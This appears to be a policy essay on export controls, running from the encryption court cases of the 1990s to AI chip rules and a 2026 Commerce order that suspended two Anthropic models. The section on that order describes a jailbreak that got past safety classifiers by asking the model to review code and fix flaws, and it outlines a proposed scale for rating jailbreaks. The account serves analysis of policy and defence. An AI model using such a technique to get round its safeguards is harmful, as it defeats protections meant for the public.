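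In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the district court's judgment in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. She concluded that requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. She held this one unlawful because officials had unlimited discretion, the president had no deadline for a decision, and courts could not review a refusal. She added that the government had not argued that publishing Bernstein's program, Snuffle, would directly and immediately endanger national security, a claim it had made about the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979.

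Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that a professor might use source code to teach, but thought most people wanted it to encrypt messages. In his view, source code was mainly a tool, and exporting it was conduct rather than speech. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it is also useful. But its ruling was narrow and left open the status of object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs.

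On 30 September, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a larger panel to rehear the case. The January 2000 rules came out before that hearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. She dismissed what was left of it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for his students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge held that encryption code was too functional to count as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed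 that holding. The panel compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot.

The judges said that national security could outweigh free speech, but that the government had to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly reduce them. They sent the case back without deciding whether the government had done so, because the rules had changed in January. *Junger* remains a precedent in four states. The Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases, so there is no national ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code.

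### What ended the controls

Commercial pressure did more than the courts to end the controls. The administration relaxed them for banks in 1997, for insurers, health companies and online merchants in 1998, and for code published on the internet only in January 2000. If court rulings had driven the change, academics who wanted to publish source code should have benefited first. The *Bernstein* ruling probably helped with the last step, but the government had already begun relaxing the controls.

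Business interests alone had not been enough to loosen the controls in 1993. Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill that year to relax them, but the House Intelligence Committee deleted it after heavy lobbying by the NSA, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. By 1999 online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were selling it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign supply undermined the main argument for the controls, because customers whom American companies had to turn away could buy from foreign ones.

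Vermeer puts more weight on consensus. He thinks the controls worked at first because the NSA had won over academics, and failed once officials stopped listening to the private sector. That is part of the explanation, but agreement was also much easier to get in 1980, when it affected a few dozen researchers rather than a whole industry.

Because Blaze and the builders of the DES machine could publish their research, officials could not go on claiming that Clipper's safeguard worked or that 56 bits was enough. But the decision to relax the controls was made by the executive branch, which had imposed them, and not by Congress or the courts. In 1999 three House committees approved a bill to lift controls on most exports, but two others approved much more restrictive versions, and it never became law.

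### Are model weights speech?

Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does. Fletcher's argument depended on people writing source code for other people to read. Model weights are produced by training, and even experts cannot read them as musicians read a score. They are closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* judges left aside. A developer could answer that researchers share weights in order to study them, and that the form of a scientific exchange shouldn't matter. That argument might protect a university laboratory, but it would be less convincing from a company selling a product. Papers about AI and the source code used for training have a much stronger claim. A 2026 lawsuit involving Anthropic raises other speech arguments.

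Even if weights were speech, a government could sometimes restrict them. Suppose officials wanted to stop a company from publishing the weights of the model that finds flaws in hospital software. They could show a court that the model had broken into copies of real hospital systems. The government had no comparable evidence against Bernstein, whose Snuffle code could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part. But the officials would also have to show that the ban would reduce the danger, which would be difficult if attackers could download a similar model from abroad.

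Congress does not have to wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech before it passes an AI licensing law. Fletcher found that the encryption rules gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked deadlines and judicial review, and Congress could avoid all three faults.

### Copying and foreign supply

Model weights, once published, are as hard to recall as PGP was, but they are harder to smuggle. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fill about 500 million pages. Copying it over a fast connection of one gigabit per second would take a thief more than two hours, which gives the company some chance to notice. The largest models also need expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on any home computer.

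Foreign equivalents also take longer to appear for AI models than they did for encryption. A competent programmer abroad could write a strong encryption program from a published paper, but reproducing a frontier model takes a large data centre and extensive knowledge that companies keep secret. A control on the newest models might therefore delay foreign access by months or longer, and hospitals could use that time to repair their software. Once a foreign company has published weights of similar ability, the control mostly hurts American developers, as the 40-bit limit did. A licensing law could require officials to check regularly for such releases, which the encryption rules did not.

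Controls on encryption and controls on AI also do different kinds of harm. Strong encryption mainly protects its user, so weakening it exposed ordinary customers to criminals. A frontier model can protect its users, but it can also help them attack others. The case for restricting some models is therefore stronger than the case for restricting encryption was.

### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer compares how governments handled encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He asks whether each technology posed serious risks, had both civilian and military uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things that a government could control.

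| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers for genetic engineering describe the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the answer on the internet's risks reflects the internet's early years.

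Vermeer concludes that no single precedent fits AI. He would borrow from nuclear governance for AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, he would leave most decisions to private bodies, as with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted institutions agreed on rules. He treats encryption as a warning and advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that relies heavily on controlling software or model weights.

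Frontier AI now resembles nuclear technology more than encryption, because newcomers struggle to compete and training requires chips that inspectors could count. But a model can become more like encryption once a company publishes its weights. Other people can then use it without paying for the training, and as chips improve they will need less special equipment to run it.

His warning about weights is sound for models that anyone can download, but too broad for models a company keeps private. Encryption controls had to stop people who wanted to publish or sell their work. A company that sells access to a private model already wants to keep the weights from thieves and competitors, so a rule requiring better security would require something it already has reason to do. A ban on publishing weights would still meet resistance from open-weight developers, whose position is much closer to Zimmermann's.

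Outsiders assessing frontier AI models are also in a weaker position than encryption's critics were. Anyone could calculate how long a 40-bit key would hold up against a brute-force search, and a charity could test the government's claims about DES by building a machine to crack it. There is no such simple check for frontier models, and researchers cannot examine an unreleased one unless its developer lets them.

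## Export controls on AI chips and model weights, 2022–2026

The Commerce Department export controls that have covered encryption since 1996 now also cover the chips used to train frontier AI, and for a time the written rules covered model weights too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They are the main legal power the US government has used over frontier AI, and Congress exempted them from most of the procedures a nuclear regulator must follow.

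### How a dual-use control works

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers full of Nvidia's AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. It looks up the servers on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a code. The code and the destination show whether the sale needs a licence. The sale may also need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that it considers a danger to national security or foreign policy.

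Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications together with BIS. A published policy sets their starting position. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" they may approve or refuse. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires BIS to tell applicants why it refused them, forbids it to charge a fee, and sets a goal of deciding most cases within 30 days.

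A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled designs in a Texas office, her employer has exported them to India. A deemed-export rule for model weights would affect AI companies' own staff. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70%. Many of those people are presumably citizens or permanent residents, to whom the deemed-export rule does not apply.

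An *is-informed letter* works faster than a change to the list. BIS privately informs a company that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk, and from then on the company needs a licence for them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS has used these letters more often in recent years. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the other three departments (S&P Global, 2026).

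### What Congress switched off, and what it left on

Most federal agencies have to publish a draft rule, take public comments and answer them. Anyone the final rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from both the comment process and this kind of court review, except in certain penalty cases.

Congress kept more power for itself. Under the U.S. Code, the president must notify one committee in each house before amending the export regulations and explain the reasons. This duty does not cover an is-informed letter to one company, because such a letter does not amend the regulations. The Commerce Department must also report to Congress by the end of each year on licensing times, enforcement and the effects of the controls. The chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand any information BIS has obtained. Senator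 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power in July 2026 to request BIS's is-informed letters on AI chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

A court can still hear a claim that a control violates the Constitution or that officials have plainly exceeded the Act, though claims of the second kind rarely succeed. In 2022 a Chinese textile company argued that the Act did not let Commerce restrict exports to a firm over human-rights abuses. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a federal appeals court, found the company unlikely to win because it had to show that Commerce had breached a clear and mandatory limit. BIS can also give the judge classified evidence in private, under a procedure described in Visual Compliance's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020).

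### From a private letter to a worldwide rule

Between 2022 and 2026 the government used nearly every form of decision available to it:

| Date | Decision | Form | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China | Private letter | None |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Published rule | After publication |
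| October 2023 | Controls on more chips and countries | Published rule | After publication |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Published rule | After publication |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Private letter | None |
| May 2025 | BIS will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Announcement | None |
| August 2025 | Government to take a share of chip revenue from China | Private agreement | None |
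| January 2026 | BIS will consider sales of H200 chips to China | Published rule | None |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access; formal repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule | Published rule | After publication |

The first chip rule covered processors that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by relying mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 made it poor at training models, but its very fast memory made it good at running them.

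In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with few limits for close allies, quotas for most other countries and refusals for rivals such as China. In a letter published by the trade association NFTC (2025), business groups told President Biden that he was acting without adequate study or consultation.

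The rule also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under the code 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Published weights were exempt, so a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them without one. Companies had a commercial reason not to do this, because they would have given up their main asset by publishing.

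In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. This is often described as the Trump administration rescinding the rule, but the formal repeal, which covered the entry for model weights, came on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months companies had to work out which parts of the unrepealed rule BIS meant to apply.

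The confusion had practical effects. A separate rule of January 2025 required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip needed a licence unless they had checked the customer. BIS wrote it after a front company had ordered chips for Huawei, possibly millions, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Warren argued in July that this rule depended on the worldwide licences in the Diffusion Rule, and that BIS had disabled it by abandoning the Diffusion Rule. If BIS had published a draft of its May decision, outsiders would have had a chance to spot this.

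### How a compute threshold ages

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was attractive because developers know before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. Hardly any model had reached that figure when BIS chose it, and the rule seemed likely to cover later frontier models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An export control with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have missed those models. Better algorithms had done more than extra computation to improve models in recent years. If such improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, and a model took 10<sup>26</sup>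 operations to train in January 2025, a model of the same ability would take about 10<sup>25</sup> by January 2027 and fall below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold every year would subject more and more ordinary models to regulation along with the dangerous ones. Replacing it with a test of dangerous abilities would provide results too late to inform the decision to start training. A compute threshold would probably be more useful for deciding who must notify a regulator and submit to tests. The regulator would then use the test results to decide whether to impose any restrictions. It would also need the power to demand compute figures, since public estimates of Claude models' training compute have usually been too high, according to Kaplan.

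### Selling permission

BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 because officials feared that China would use it in supercomputers. In July the administration said it would allow the sales again as part of a trade agreement with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip". Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted him in a letter of protest, arguing that security controls lose credibility once they are up for negotiation.

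In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Former officials quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) pointed out that the 2018 Act forbids fees for licences. One of them, now a lawyer, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were a side deal rather than a licence fee. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The companies had the clearest standing to sue but little reason to, because they had just got the sales they wanted. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement the agreement.

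The next deal had a firmer legal basis. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20, and that the government would take 25%. A formal rule followed on 15 January, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application if the exporter certifies that its shipments of the chip to China do not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers and do not delay American orders, that the buyer screens remote users, and that an independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment.

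The testing requirement also provided a way around the 2018 Act's ban on charging a fee for a licence. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. In the same week, Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips under a trade statute that lets the president impose tariffs for national security. The tariff exempts many of the chips meant for American use and costs Nvidia about as much as the fee would have.

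The government may not have earned much from either deal. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, to steer them towards Chinese chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, although it still made $2.4 billion in one quarter from less advanced chips in China.

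### Smugglers, rented chips and an overstretched office

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators asked about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He denied sharing sensitive information with her and said he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and the Justice Department is also investigating.

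Warren told the hearing that the main question was why the government had let Nvidia put its profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Congress kept hearings like this one as a check, and they can work, but this one came more than four years after the first letter to Nvidia.

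A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them if it can rent access to them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export unless the foreigner could download it. By that reasoning, answering a question from someone in Paris through an American chatbot is not an export either, but the June 2026 letter to Anthropic put that position in doubt.

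The November 2026 rule narrows the gap for chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That equals about 760 H200s, enough to complete a training run of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. Such a run is a tenth of the old threshold for model weights, but Kaplan's figures suggest runs below 10<sup>26</sup> can matter.

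It is also unclear who is accountable for this rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The Act lets the president draw on other agencies, so this may be lawful, but the National Security Council works inside the White House and its staff rarely testify to Congress.

BIS has to apply the rules, whoever writes them. In another July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that BIS had processed 20% fewer applications than in an average year from 2019 to 2023. BIS had reportedly declined to add more than 100 foreign companies to the Entity List after officials flagged them as risks. Warren also asked for the legally required annual report for 2024. She opposes the administration and relied partly on press reports, but the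 applications figure comes from BIS's own annual reports. S&P Global adds that BIS had not added any organisation to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More inspectors would help against smuggling, but they cannot enforce rules that the administration has suspended. One such rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. BIS published it in September 2025 and suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

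Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls failed and probably backfired, because they pushed China to build cheap, open models. The gap between American and Chinese models did narrow, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth mostly reflects what price-conscious developers choose, and free weights would be popular even if they were a year behind. The narrowing gap makes it hard to argue that chip controls alone can preserve a long lead, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows how close Chinese companies would be if they had been able to buy every chip they wanted.

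### Speed, secrecy and favours

Officials have good reason not to publish draft controls, because foreign buyers would learn from a draft what to stockpile. In 2022 officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The letter to Nvidia took effect at once, and a public rule for all companies followed within weeks. Officials may also rely on intelligence that they cannot publish, and they can use a letter to deal with one suspicious customer without warning others.

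This argument supports acting first and explaining afterwards, which BIS did in October 2022 and again in November 2026, when it put the rule into force immediately and took comments for 60 days. It does not justify how the government relaxed controls. BIS issued the H200 rule without public comment, even though nobody could have used advance notice to stockpile chips that were still forbidden.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Competitors cannot tell from a private letter whether they would get the same treatment, and a company that will need another licence has little reason to contest an earlier one. Warren, in a letter about the H200 published by the Senate Banking Committee, said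 the public deserved a fact-based process instead of decisions made at donor dinners. She did not prove that any donor bought a decision, though the administration cannot easily rule it out without publishing its reasons.

Kessler answered calls for more rules by saying he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The Diffusion Rule supports his point about the amount of regulation, since it was long, complicated and unpopular with allies. But a short rule can also bind everyone equally, and BIS could set an expiry date for every is-informed letter, after which it would have to publish a rule or let the requirement lapse.

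### The annual defence bill

Congress is now trying to take back some of this discretion. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on the day of the Nvidia hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one they needed. By 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, and neither house had voted on it.

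The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing their location. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose between methods such as location checks and "periodic" audits, and would have up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. Nvidia has meanwhile announced that foreign companies renting out its chips will have to run software that lets the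 US government audit the chips' locations.

The most important provision for public accountability is a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy once had a similar period. But since the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress can block a licence only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. Opponents of a sale that the president wants would therefore normally need two thirds of both houses. The government would still have to tell Congress about a sale before it happened.

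## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter covering two of its AI models. The department had earlier used this kind of private notice to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to a model, as Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

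### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

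Some of Fable 5's safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that got past them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and 24 hours of hurried exchanges followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

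The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

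On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also let Anthropic restore access for its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

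The government spent two weeks deciding which American organisations could regain access to Mythos 5, although the order's text did not bar Americans from using either model. An export rule therefore also controlled access within the United States.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and officials then used export controls as a last resort.

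Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the statement, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and rival models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

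The two accounts can mostly both be true, because the two sides disagree about how much the jailbreak unlocked. A company that thought the flaw was trivial might well refuse to take down its main product, and officials who thought it was grave would describe that as a refusal to act. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks the accounts cannot both be true. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he points out that nothing public shows which to believe.

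Only Anthropic has published evidence on that question. On 30 June it acknowledged that, in one case, the jailbroken model had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. That is good evidence that this result was harmless, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because officials may have feared what else it would reveal. Fable 5 without its safeguards is roughly Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request would have given the public a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Anthropic says nobody had found such a jailbreak, although testers inside and outside the company had tried for thousands of hours.

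More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. They argued that attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere, while defenders had lost a useful tool. Krikorian cites a British government test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equal, and Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview. His point about defenders is better supported, because Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 bugs in a single Firefox release after Mythos Preview found them, though this also gives Mozilla a reason to want such models available.

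In response to the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, using four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, but it might score high on the third because the prompt seems to have been simple. On 12 June, neither officials nor the industry had an agreed scale of this sort.

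### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to see what he had relied on. He cited two provisions.

The first is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Such services would want a model that finds software flaws. But the order also covered people such as a nurse in Canada, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use he meant.

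The best defence of such a wide ban is that a spy can open an account in a friendly country. Semafor reports that American officials worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would justify checking customers carefully, and perhaps limiting Mythos 5 to an approved list, but it is a poor reason to forbid every foreigner to use Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis but finds no precedent for using this section against the whole world.

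The second provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits AI better because it does not depend on a list of countries. But four members of the House of Representatives argued in a letter to Lutnick that the Act requires consultation between departments and public notice before officials can treat a technology as emerging. If they are right, Lutnick combined the speed of an is-informed letter under the first provision with the worldwide reach of the second, but skipped the procedure the second requires.

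Both provisions apply only to exports, and even a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS's opinions on remote use, which date back to 2009, support the same conclusion and were still on its website in June.

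Commerce could reply that a model's answers leak the technology gradually, because a rival can ask a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though programmers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Distillation may be more practical than recovering source code this way. But because it takes so many questions, it is a reason to watch for unusually heavy use, and a request for help with a spreadsheet does not reveal the technology.

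Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. Officials could treat dangerous answers as the export, since the rules cover information needed to develop certain controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. He thinks this is arguable, but the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Officials could also treat the weights as the export, which fits the law best. The Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for weights was still in the regulations in June. If the model was above the entry's compute threshold, the entry would have affected foreign employees who handle the weights, not customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein adds that shutting out those employees might have removed some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak.

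The rules also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic, but it would have been hard to combine with Anthropic's main defence, that customers never receive the model, because software that nobody receives is hard to describe as published. If Commerce argued that every answer releases the technology, then Anthropic arguably published Fable 5 by offering its answers to the general public, and published software needs no licence. The exemption would not help with Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

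The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle part of the argument by letting BIS control foreigners' remote access to technology already under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. But a pending bill is limited evidence of what an older law means, since legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to show that a model was a controlled item.

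### The case that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, depended on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, saying the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

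Besides arguing that access is not an export, Legion relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's February decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion would still have had a difficult case, since it had sued in the circuit whose demanding test the Chinese textile company failed to meet in 2022.

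Legion dropped its suit once foreigners had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The case therefore ended without a final ruling, as the hydrogen-bomb and Bernstein cases had. Anthropic, which had the clearest grounds to sue, negotiated instead. Because no court has finally ruled on the theory Commerce used, Commerce can use it again.

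### Who decided, and who could object

On the first of the five questions, a Senate-confirmed official made the decision under a published statute. But no statute defines how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop a company from offering it, and only one department had to agree. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

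The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and of its legal basis from a news agency that obtained Lutnick's letter. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger. When a House member asked Kessler about Jassy's reported warning, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had carried out that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible if CAISI thought the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards, or changed its mind during June. Publishing CAISI's findings would show which explanation is right, but Krikorian writes that the administration told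 CAISI to stop publishing while the order was in force.

Lutnick also described the goal in different ways. In his second letter, he wrote about the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. When he announced the end of the controls, he said the government had been working to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A company could not test for that alignment the way it could test a jailbreak fix.

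Members of both parties objected. Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. At the July hearing, Democrat Pramila Jayapal worried about improvised enforcement, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. None of these legislators could lift the order or make Lutnick justify it before he acted.

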